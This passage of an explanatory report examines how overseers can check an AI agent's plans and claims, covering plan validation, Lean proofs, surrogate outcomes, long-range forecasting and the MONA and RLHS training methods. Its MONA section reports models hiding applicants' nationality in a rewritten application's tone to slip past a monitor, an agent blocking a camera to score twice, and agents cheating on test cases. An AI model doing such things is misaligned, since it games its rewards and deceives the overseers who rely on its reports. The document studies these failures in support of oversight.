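Plan validation means checking whether, in every order a plan allows, all its actions can be carried out and the plan reaches a stated goal. Nebel and Bäckström proved that this takes only polynomial time if the actions are unconditional, meaning that each has a single set of preconditions and a single set of effects. Projection remains NP-hard for the same actions.

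Their method never lists the orders. It takes each precondition *p* of each event *e* and tests three things:

1. *p* is true at the start, or some event before *e* makes it true.
2. No event that could fall either before or after *e* makes *p* false.
3. If an event before *e* makes *p* false, another event between the two makes it true again.

To test the goal, the checker adds a final event that has the goal as its precondition.

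Nebel and Bäckström give an example in symbols that can be restated with a storeroom. Two caretakers each unlock the door and later lock it, and nobody knows how their visits overlap. When both have finished, a guard sets an alarm that works only if the door is locked. The claim that the alarm will work passes all three tests, because locking makes the required condition true, nothing can happen at the same time as the guard's visit, and each caretaker's unlocking is followed by that caretaker's locking. The alarm will work in all six possible orders. With ten caretakers there would be more than two quadrillion orders, but the checker would only have to find the locking that follows each of ten unlockings. Dean and Boddy's fast approximate method for projection fails to report that the alarm gets set, even with two caretakers.

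Nebel and Bäckström proved by induction that the method is sound, even though its tests seem circular. The tests assume that each event has its intended effect, such as locking the door, but an event has that effect only if its own preconditions hold, which is what the checker is trying to find out. One way to see why the method is still sound is to suppose that a plan passes every test but goes wrong in some order. That order must contain an earliest event whose precondition fails. All the events before it worked, so they had exactly the effects that the tests assumed. The tests therefore guarantee that the precondition holds, which contradicts the supposition.

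If the model leaves out the damage from overcharging, so that recharging is unconditional, the robot's plan fails at once. The robot must be in the hall to enter room A, but the trip to room B could take it out of the hall first. The planner can fix this by requiring the robot to come back from the phone before it goes to recharge, and every precondition then passes.

An overseer can check a causal story in much the same way, testing each link while assuming the earlier ones hold. If every link holds under the conditions that the others produce, no link can be the first to fail. The overseer must still run the second test, checking whether anything else that might be happening could undo a condition the story needs. In the robot's world, this means going through a short list of events, but a city has no such list, so the overseer has to search for defeaters.

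Validation is easier than projection because a validator can reject a plan as soon as any event might fail, whereas projection must give the right answer even for orders in which some events fail. Nebel and Bäckström noticed that all the proofs that projection is hard for unconditional actions rely on events that fail. When they redefined a necessary consequence to require that every event up to that point can be carried out, finding necessary consequences took polynomial time too, but finding possible consequences remained NP-complete.

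Calling a plan valid means claiming that every step will work, as well as that the goal will be reached. This larger claim is easier to check than the claim about the goal alone, but the validator rejects some plans that are bound to succeed. Suppose one clerk prints a report, which requires the printer to be on, and another clerk turns the printer off, which requires having the printed report in hand. The report gets printed in either order. But if the second clerk goes first, they have no report in hand, so their step fails and the plan isn't valid.

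### When effects depend on the circumstances

Projection is hard in these results only because the order of events is unknown. If the order is known, going through the events one at a time predicts the outcome in polynomial time. The theorem is therefore no evidence that checking is easier than predicting when an action sets off a known sequence of steps.

The advantage also disappears, in terms of complexity classes, when an action's effect depends on the circumstances. For example, recharging the robot might fill an empty battery but ruin a full one. For plans that may include such actions, validating the plan and projecting its necessary consequences are both co-NP-complete. Most actions that an overseer cares about are of this kind. A road charge, for instance, affects drivers with a train station nearby differently from drivers without one.

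Because the problem is in co-NP, a false claim that a plan works still has a short refutation. Someone who finds an order in which the plan fails can write down that order for the overseer to step through. Nebel and Bäckström also describe a fast test that never accepts an incorrect plan but rejects some correct ones. The test requires every effect that the plan's author says will not occur to have a condition that can never be true at the relevant time. The robot's plan would pass this test for damage, because only recharging fills the battery and the plan recharges it only once. An overseer could ask an agent to use only plans that pass such a test, but this would exclude the good plans that fail it.

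All of this assumes that the planner knows everything about the starting state and that nothing except the plan changes the world. If the effects are also uncertain, both tasks involve calculating probabilities, which can be harder still.

### Finding and checking claims about programs

Computer scientists have studied the same two tasks for software. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018), in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, define an analyzer as a method that takes a program and returns a true statement about it. A verifier takes a program and a statement about it, and answers "true" or "don't know".

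This short program shows the difference:

```
x = 0
y = 0
while x < n:
    y = y + 2*x + 1
    x = x + 1
```

Somebody who wants to know what the program does to a whole number *n* could run it for a few values and look for a pattern. Now suppose its author states that *y* equals *x*² every time the loop begins. A statement that stays true each time round a loop is an invariant. To check it, the reader confirms that it is true at the start, where both numbers are 0, and that one trip round the loop preserves it:

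*x*² + 2*x* + 1 = (*x* + 1)²

The loop stops when *x* reaches *n*, so *y* ends up as *n*². The check takes two steps, however many times the loop runs.

If the author had said only that *y* is never 7, the same check would have failed, even though the claim is true. That claim allows *y* = 6 and *x* = 0, which would make the next value of *y* 7. A verifier with no other information would have to return "don't know". The invariant *y* = *x*² is a stronger statement but easier to confirm, because it rules out that combination of values.

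Cousot and colleagues proved that any analyzer can be turned into an equally powerful verifier, which runs the analyzer and checks whether the result implies the statement. If there are only finitely many possible statements, a verifier can also be turned into an equally powerful analyzer, which tries every statement on the verifier and keeps the strongest that passes. This requires the verifier to be reasonable. For instance, if it can prove two statements separately, it must also be able to prove their combination. With infinitely many statements, no general method turns a verifier into an analyzer.

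The proof uses statements of the form "given the input 0, this program stops within *n* steps". A verifier only has to run the program for *n* steps and see whether it stops. An analyzer of equal power would have to return the exact number of steps for every program that stops and report no limit for every program that doesn't. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Wentworth's example changes if the claim includes a limit. There may be no way to check a claim that a program halts, but anyone can check a claim that it halts within a thousand steps. An agent can often make a forecast checkable in the same way, by saying how much will change and by when.

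The theorem is about whether a method exists, however slow. An analyzer that has to try a trillion statements counts as equivalent to a verifier that checks one, although the difference would matter a lot to an overseer. For any interesting property of what programs compute, a verifier that is never wrong can't confirm every true statement either, and must sometimes answer "don't know".

### Proofs that a machine has checked

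Checking takes less computation in formal mathematics than anywhere else. Lean is a language in which people and AI systems write theorems and proofs. Its design lets a small trusted program, the kernel, check proofs from an untrusted source, regardless of who wrote them or why (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*).

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof came out of months of guided work with the AI system Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and has no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the full proof in 27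 minutes and 42 seconds. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

They could do this without following the argument, because the kernel accepts only steps its rules allow. A defeater can't overturn a valid proof, since extra facts never make a proved theorem false.

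The kernel could contain a mistake. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers during 2026. Developers responded with more independent checkers, including some with formal proofs of correctness. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked.

People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. But whole numbers in Lean include 0, so the statement is false when *a* = *b* = *c* = 0. An expert would spot this easily, but a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions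 beyond Mathlib. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed might have assumed so.

GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one exotic four-dimensional sphere exists, while the accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many. The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case because experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

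Ordinary software is harder to check. The Qwen Team, an AI developer, writes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that coding agents now produce complex solutions easily, and that checking them reliably has become the harder part. It explains that any checker can test only a stand-in for what people want, and that training an agent to pass the test widens the gap between the two. Part of this problem goes away if the agent makes a definite claim about what its code will do, because the checker can then test that claim without knowing everything else the user wants.

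A claim about the physical world also depends on how well the formal model matches the thing it describes. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which engineers use to describe moving fluids, can blow up in a finite time, meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit. Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the proof came with a formal version in Lean. The theorem is correct about the equations, but nobody expects real water to blow up, because the equations treat a fluid as perfectly smooth and water is made of molecules.

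The robot's corrected plan has the same weakness. A checker can prove that the call will go through in every order the plan allows, because the model contains a rule that a robot in room A with coins can make a call. If the phone is out of order, the proof is still valid, but the robot can't reach its master. Someone has to go into room A and try the phone to find out whether it works.

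## Effects that arrive too late to be observed

Someone can try a phone to find out whether it works, but a city that introduces a road charge to find out whether it cuts asthma admissions within ten years has to decide on the charge ten years before the count comes in. Christiano's 40-year delay rules out waiting for the result in training, and an overseer who has to approve a single action can't wait out a long delay either.

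Delay also stops the overseer from learning from mistakes. A doctor who misjudges a dose may see the patient again that week and do better with the next one, but a planner who misjudges a road charge may approve several more for the same bad reasons before the first result arrives. The overseer also cannot find out how accurate the agent's long-range forecasts are. An agent that makes one ten-year forecast a month will have made 108 after nine years, and none will have come due. By the time they do, its developers will probably have replaced it, so the results will show only how accurate a system no longer in use was.

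### How doubt builds up along a chain

Suppose an agent's causal story has six links, and the overseer has checked each one and is 90% confident in it. If the links are independent, meaning that whether one holds makes no difference to the chances of the others, the probability that all six hold is:

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Every step looks solid, yet the whole story is only slightly more likely than not to be true. Raising confidence in one step to 99% hardly helps, since it brings confidence in the whole story only to 58%. To be 90% confident in the whole story, the overseer would need to be more than 98% confident in every step.

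But links are often not independent. The probability that a whole chain holds is the probability of the first link times the probability of the second *given that the first holds*, and so on down the chain. With six links at 90% each, the true figure can be anywhere from 40% to 90%. It is 90% if the links all hold or all fail together, as they might if all six rest on one traffic model that has a 90% chance of being right. It drops to 40% if no two links ever fail in the same circumstances, because the six 10% chances of failure then add up to 60%. The same circumstance can make one link more likely to hold and another less likely. For example, a steep road charge makes it more likely that people will drive less, but also that voters will elect a mayor who abolishes it.

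A broken link in the chain doesn't prove that the effect won't happen. Asthma admissions might fall because people who gave up driving got fitter from walking, even if the air was no cleaner. Multiplying the probabilities along the chain gives the probability that the effect comes about in the way the agent described, but the action can also produce it in other ways.

Time adds doubt too, because some defeaters get a new chance every year. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, give the standard formula for an event with probability *f* in each of *T* periods:

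P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

A 5% chance each year that the city abolishes the charge means a 40% chance that it does so within ten years. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a 1% annual risk of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century. Forecasters who add up the yearly figures get 100%, and those who average them get 1%.

This formula also assumes independence. Suppose nobody knows whether the annual risk is 2% or zero, and the two are equally likely. The average is still 1% a year, but the risk over a century is about 43% instead of 63%, because each peaceful year is evidence that the risk is zero.

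### An early sign that misled doctors

People who can't wait for an outcome often measure something that comes sooner. For example, cancer researchers may measure whether a tumor shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live. An early measurement used in place of a later outcome is called a surrogate.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested a surrogate that had a plausible causal story behind it. After a heart attack, some patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. The hypothesis was that drugs which suppress these beats would prevent sudden deaths. The researchers enrolled patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, and randomly gave them either the drug or a placebo. They stopped the use of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) gives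 the deaths among 1,498 patients after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on the placebo. Tests had shown in every patient that the drugs reduced extra heartbeats, which was the first step in the expected benefit. An overseer could have confirmed that step and still approved a treatment that more than doubled the death rate. Other early signs would not have revealed the danger, because the two groups had similar rates of fainting, angina, heart failure and further non-fatal heart attacks. The researchers could not explain the extra deaths, and they found them only because they counted deaths and the deaths came within months. A ten-month trial would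 have missed the harm if it had taken twenty years to appear.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated a condition that a good surrogate has to meet. Once the surrogate is known, knowing whether someone had the treatment must add no information about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In CAST, this would mean that two patients with the same heartbeat record had the same chance of survival, even if only one of them was taking the drug. The most likely explanation of the deaths is that the drugs also affected the heart in some way that did not show up in the count of extra beats.

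Even when the whole effect passes through the surrogate, Prentice's condition can fail if a hidden factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out. For example, people who like an online service tend to use it more and stay subscribed longer, so heavy use predicts loyalty in the company's records. But a redesign that makes everyone click more doesn't make anyone like the service. Short-term use can even rise while long-term loyalty falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for cases with such hidden factors.

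### Combining several early signs

A single surrogate rarely captures everything an action does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Suppose a school district wants to know whether smaller classes will raise the graduation rate. It has run an experiment with class sizes but has only test scores so far. It also has older records that show pupils' scores and whether they graduated, but not the size of their classes. The surrogate index is the outcome that the older records predict for a pupil with given scores *s* and background *x*:

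index(*s*, *x*) = E[outcome | *s*, *x*]

The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average index in small classes and in ordinary ones. In the simplest version, this is a weighted sum. If small classes raise math scores by 4 points and reading by 2, and each extra point goes with a graduation rate that is 0.5 percentage points higher for math and 0.3 for reading, the estimate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points. (These figures are invented.)

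The method needs three assumptions:

- Nothing that affects the outcomes also influenced who got the treatment, apart from differences that the analysis allows for. Random assignment takes care of this.
- The surrogates together meet Prentice's condition.
- People with the same surrogates and background have the same average outcome in the older records as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

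Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group, and followed them for nine years. Over those 36 quarters, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to estimate this effect from the early quarters alone. They built the index from people's early employment, earnings and welfare payments, using the records of 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares their estimates with estimates made by assuming that the average effect so far will last.

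| Quarters of data | Assuming the early effect lasts | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After a year and a half, the index's estimate was within half a point of the nine-year result, while the simpler method's estimate was nearly double that result. Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, so employment rose quickly and the gap between the groups then narrowed. The index could account for this because the records from the other places showed how much early employment mattered in the long run.

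The result is impressive, but Athey and colleagues needed nine years of data to establish that six quarters were enough. After three quarters the index was still a third too low, which nobody could have known at the time. They also used the full data to check two assumptions, which an overseer still waiting for the outcome can't do. With six quarters of surrogates, they found no clear violation of Prentice's condition. Comparability failed slightly, since people in Riverside did about one point worse than similar people elsewhere.

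Without the assumptions, the early data establish very little. If Prentice's condition might fail to any degree, the six-quarter data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. If comparability might fail instead, the range is from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise.

Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Each new case would still have to resemble the old ones. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog gives the example of judging a training program in Guatemala by how early employment relates to later employment in Mexico.

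Companies that run many experiments can more easily build such a record. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) applied the method to 200 tests at Netflix. If Netflix had launched every change for which the index showed a significant gain, a direct measurement after two months would have supported 79% of the launches. Netflix would have missed 35% of the changes that the direct measurement supported. Many companies use cruder methods. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. With a factor of one, this is the method that went wrong in Riverside.

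These assumptions are less likely to hold for a program proposed by an AI agent than for a past job program. The records show how early employment related to later outcomes when people found work in the usual ways. An agent that searches for the largest effect at six quarters might propose paying employers to keep people on for exactly eighteen months. The index would then predict a large long-term gain, even if everyone lost their job the following week.

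### What long-range forecasters have managed

An overseer could also look at how well the agent forecasts over months or a few years, and assume that some of this skill carries over to decades. This assumption is hard to test because it requires precise forecasts that someone scores decades later. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1977 put the average fuel efficiency of American cars at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, which could refer to new cars or to every car on the road. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if, say, a government agency stops collecting reliable figures. The claim about asthma admissions would have this problem if hospitals changed how they recorded asthma.

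Tetlock and colleagues had a rare set of forecasts they could score. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports scores as AUC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasting scores 1. On 25-year forecasts of nuclear status, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Borders were harder to predict, with a score of 0.86 even at five years, but no score fell below 0.75.

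These scores are far better than skeptics about long-range forecasting would expect, but the questions were fairly easy. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they note that Pakistan was obviously more likely than Ireland to get the bomb. AUC also measures only ranking, so a forecaster who gave Pakistan 20% and Ireland 10% would do as well on that pair as one who gave them 95% and 1%. The researchers acknowledge small samples, a flawed probability scale and forecasters who had little time to think. The results also depend partly on luck, since the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

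Specialists forecast better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even at short range. Accuracy also fell faster on borders as forecasts extended further into the future. So a short-range test may show which subjects an expert, or an agent, understands well enough to forecast further ahead. This is only weak evidence, because it compares just two subjects.

A forecast of an event is also easier to score than a forecast of an action's effect. Anyone can see whether Pakistan declared itself a nuclear power, but to score a claim about what a treaty did to prevent this, someone has to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. An agent could be very good at predicting asthma admissions and still not know how much a road charge changes them.

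Exchanging reasons may not settle a disagreement about the distant future. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares estimates of threats to humanity's survival from specialists and from "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run danger from AI. The two groups discussed their reasons for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

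### Scoring actions by the overseer's foresight

MONA, the training method from Farquhar and colleagues, avoids waiting for late effects by replacing future rewards with the overseer's forecast. The agent gains nothing by tampering with how people measure its later results, but it still has an incentive to make each action look good to the overseer.

Besides the programming experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model penalized any mention of nationality.

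With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to covertly signal nationality through its tone. In one example, a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the model presented these finances as healthy in the rewritten application. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it described the margin as extremely thin. The monitor almost never flagged a problem. Switching the nationality labels sharply reduced the model's accuracy, which showed that it was using them, but did not change the MONA model's accuracy.

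The third test was a simple grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then scores twice. The MONA agent scored once, as intended. The researchers then added errors to the overseer's foresight. With large errors, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do the task well, but at some planning horizons it still performed well without cheating.

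MONA worked in the loan experiment, but the MONA model made less accurate decisions than the cheating model because it gave up information that predicted the answer. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think monitoring is a better first step. MONA also doesn't help when a model can cheat in a single action, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers.

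The safety argument for MONA is that the agent learns only plans whose merits the overseer can see. That depends on how the overseer decides what to approve, and Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. Under the strictest, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a looser rule, approving any step the overseer can see is useful, will often be the right choice.

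The overseer could also hand the forecast to a better predictor, such as a team of researchers or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. This would allow cleverer plans, but the overseer might then approve steps without understanding them. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signs of nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would see the market's price, approve the rewritten application and reward the cheating. A causal story could help, because the overseer could ask why the traders expect the application to do well.

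Approval based on real results brings the original problem back. The researchers scored each rewritten application by passing it to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether that copy made the right decision. The agent soon learned to slant its wording to reveal the applicant's nationality to the copy.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval from a trained model instead of a perfect overseer. In the original project's published results, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, and the MONA agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time and never cheated. Heath trained one model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior and another to predict cheating, and used the difference as the approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072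 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agents may have had too little practice. An agent that rarely completes the task also has few chances to cheat, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

### Showing the rater a simulated future

In RLHS, which Liang and colleagues tried in their simulated shop, raters see a simulated outcome before they score the chatbot. Besides ratings and regret, the researchers measured how well customers did. Customers scored −1 for a product that lacked what they needed and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. In the study with 200 people, customers of the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes averaged 0.43. Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing.

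The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. In one set of training runs with simulated customers, Liang and colleagues replaced the large model that simulated outcomes with the chatbot's own, much smaller model. Customers' average score fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still well above the −0.71 with immediate ratings. Their explanation is that the simulation can leave out the conversation and start from the facts about the product. A chatbot that lies about a television can raise the customer's hopes but can't improve the simulated television, so it gains nothing from the lie.

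Consistent errors in the simulator are more dangerous. If it always overestimated how long cheap televisions last, the chatbot would learn to recommend them, and the raters would keep seeing satisfied customers. Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent trained on the results of a perfect simulator would have much the same incentives as one trained on real outcomes, including incentives to cheat over several steps. An imperfect simulator at least gives the agent no reason to exploit real-world features that the simulator leaves out.

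The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees *N* steps into the future comes close to judging the whole future if *N* is large. As a share of the most that could be at stake, their bound on the error works out to γᴺ⁺¹, where γ is the weight of each step's outcome relative to the step before. For fifty steps, the bound is less than half a percent when γ = 0.9, but 60% when γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weakest for an overseer who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

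In the shop, the simulator mainly had to look up whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need something more elaborate. To simulate ten years of a road charge, a model would have to forecast how drivers, bus companies and voters react to the charge and to one another, and the overseer would have to judge whether to believe the forecast.

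## Effects that depend on many interacting causes

An overseer who confirms every link in one causal story about the road charge can still be wrong about its net effect on people's lungs, because the charge also affects them in ways the story leaves out.

### True links and a wrong total

Suppose the city still has 2,000 asthma admissions a year, and the agent now proposes a higher charge. It states that cleaner air in the center will cut admissions by 8%, or 160 a year. The overseer checks each link against data from other cities, and every link holds at the strength the agent gave. (These figures are invented too.)

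But two defeaters are at work as well. Traffic diverted to the ring road, past the housing estates, adds 90 admissions, and the bus company's old diesels add 20. These two changes also interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The old buses use the ring road, and when the diverted traffic holds them up, they idle beside the estates. That adds another 70:

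−160 + 90 + 20 + 70 = +20

The charge therefore raises admissions by 1%, even though every link in the agent's story was true. The agent may not have meant to mislead anyone, but an agent that chose which links to present in order to persuade would be more dangerous.

| What the overseer takes into account | Admissions a year |
|---|---|
| No charge | 2,000 |
| The stated path | 1,840 |
| The stated path and the diverted traffic | 1,930 |
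| The stated path and the old buses | 1,860 |
| All three, with their separate effects added up | 1,950 |
| All three, with the interaction | 2,020 |

An overseer who found both defeaters but studied them one at a time would still approve the charge, expecting 50 fewer admissions.

Even a complete list of paths might not settle the question, because the net effect is a small difference between large numbers. Suppose the overseer knows about all four terms in the sum but has estimated each with a typical error of 20%. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is about 40 admissions, twice the net effect. The overseer could then be only about 70% confident that the charge does any harm.

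The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of factors. With 20 factors that might matter, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If each factor can be on or off, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576. At an hour each, the pairs would take one analyst about five weeks of full-time work, and the combinations would take nearly 120 years of working day and night.

Few real systems need such a full check. If factors interact only in pairs, then 211 numbers (a baseline, 20 separate effects and 190 pair effects) determine the outcomes of all million combinations. But the overseer needs some reason to believe that no three factors interact. The overseer could also measure the total effect without tracing each path. If a government introduced the charge in randomly chosen cities and compared their admissions with those of other cities, the result would include the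 effects of paths that nobody had thought of. In the heart-drug trial, counting deaths in this way revealed a harm that nobody could explain. For a road charge, the method needs many cities and possibly many years.

### What could stop an effect, and what else follows

AI researchers met the same difficulties decades ago, when they tried to write down in formal logic what actions do. The first, the qualification problem, is that the list of things that could prevent an action from having its usual effect has no natural end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the rule that turning the ignition key starts the car. The rule fails if the battery is dead, the tank is empty, someone has stuffed a potato into the tailpipe, and so on. Conditions can also change after someone checks them, so a driver who has just inspected the tailpipe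 can't be sure it stayed clear while they walked to the driver's seat.

Logicians dealt with this by treating such rules as defaults. The car starts when the key turns unless there is a known reason why it won't, and anyone who discovers a new exception can add it without discarding the rule. In one version, the reasoner assumes that no unknown preconditions exist. People have to reason this way to get anything done, but an overseer who does so assumes that no unlisted factor would prevent the outcome the agent describes, which is what is in doubt.

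Defaults can also fail to pick out the right story. Suppose somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a turkey. The default is that things stay as they are. In the obvious story the turkey dies, which breaks the default once. In another story the gun unloads itself during the wait and the turkey survives, which also breaks it once. A reasoner who prefers the story with the fewest surprises can't choose between them. People reject the second story because nothing caused the gun to unload, and some later theories added a requirement that changes have causes. So an overseer should not accept a causal story merely because it contains few surprises.

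The other difficulty is the ramification problem, which concerns the indirect effects of an action. For example, someone who walks into a room also brings their shirt into it. Such effects often depend on the state of other things. In one standard example, a suitcase has two locks, and opening one lock opens the suitcase only if the other is already open. Someone who tested each lock with the other shut would conclude that neither affects whether the suitcase opens. The old buses are a milder case, since most of the harm they do depends on the diverted traffic. In Nebel and Bäckström's results, checking a plan also stops being easy when actions have effects of this kind.

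A causal story that traces one path from an action to an effect can't show that the list of preconditions is complete or that the action has no other route to the same outcome. The overseer can at least ignore most ramifications. For example, the charge's effect on shop rents doesn't matter to a claim about asthma unless higher rents push families out to the estates by the ring road.

### Confirming a probability

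An honest agent would rarely say that a road charge will cut admissions. It would say that the charge will probably do so, perhaps with a probability of 0.7. This kind of claim is harder to check. To show that something *can* happen, the agent needs to describe only one way in which it happens. To show that it happens with probability 0.7, somebody has to add up all the ways:

P(effect) = sum over all cases of P(case) × P(effect in that case)

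*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) illustrates this with a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time, and digging again does no harm if the moat is already there. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat to hold back the waves, and 1/4 if there isn't. The plan is to dig twice and then build.

| How the castle gets built | Probability |
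|---|---|
| The first dig makes a moat, and the castle stands | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| Only the second dig makes a moat, and the castle stands | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
| Neither dig makes a moat, but the castle stands anyway | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 |
| Total | 7/16 = 0.4375 |

No single row is enough to confirm a claim that the plan succeeds with a probability above 0.4, because the most likely route contributes only 0.25. The chance of success also depends on the order of the steps. With three digs and two attempts to build, it is about 65.6% if all the digging comes first and about 67.2% if the last dig comes between the two attempts. The second order is better because a failed attempt can destroy the moat.

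The sand-castle world has two conditions, moat and castle, and so four possible states. A checker can go through a plan step by step and update the probability of each state. Littman and colleagues showed that this kind of check takes polynomial time when the description of the world lists every state. But people usually describe a world by its conditions, and 20 conditions already give more than a million states. With these compact descriptions, deciding whether a given plan succeeds with more than a given probability is PP-complete.

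PP is the class of yes-or-no questions that ask whether more than half of a huge number of cases come out "yes", where each case is quick to check. The hardest questions in the class are called PP-complete. The standard example asks whether a logical formula built from on-off conditions is true for more than half of their possible settings. PP contains NP and co-NP, and most researchers believe that no fast method exists for PP-complete questions.

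The proof that checking a plan is this hard uses a plan with only one step. Littman and colleagues imagine an action that sets each condition by a fair coin toss and reaches the goal if the resulting settings make the formula true. The plan succeeds with probability above one half exactly when most settings satisfy the formula. Evaluating one action in a world with enough relevant conditions is therefore as hard as answering any question in PP, so the difficulty does not depend on long chains of events.

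Being told a plan's probability of success hardly helps an overseer evaluate the plan. Suppose the overseer could quickly check whether the probability is above any given figure. They could try 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten checks would locate the probability to within a thousandth, without any claim from the agent. So checking can't be much easier than predicting unaided. The agent can still save the overseer the work of finding a good plan. Littman and colleagues showed that finding one is at least as hard as evaluating one, and it may well be harder. They also showed that evaluating a plan that repeats its steps is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even when nothing is left to chance.

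These results concern exact answers in the worst case, and an overseer can usually accept an approximate one. Anyone who has the model can simulate the plan by tossing the coins on a computer. After 10,000 runs, the share of successes will be within about one percentage point of the true probability 95% of the time, however many conditions there are. That is accurate enough to check a claim of 0.7 but not to estimate the chance of a rare disaster, because a one-in-a-million event would probably not occur in any of the runs. The simulation also has to include the diverted traffic and the old buses, or its estimate will be wrong no matter how many times it is run.

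### Questioning a powerful prover

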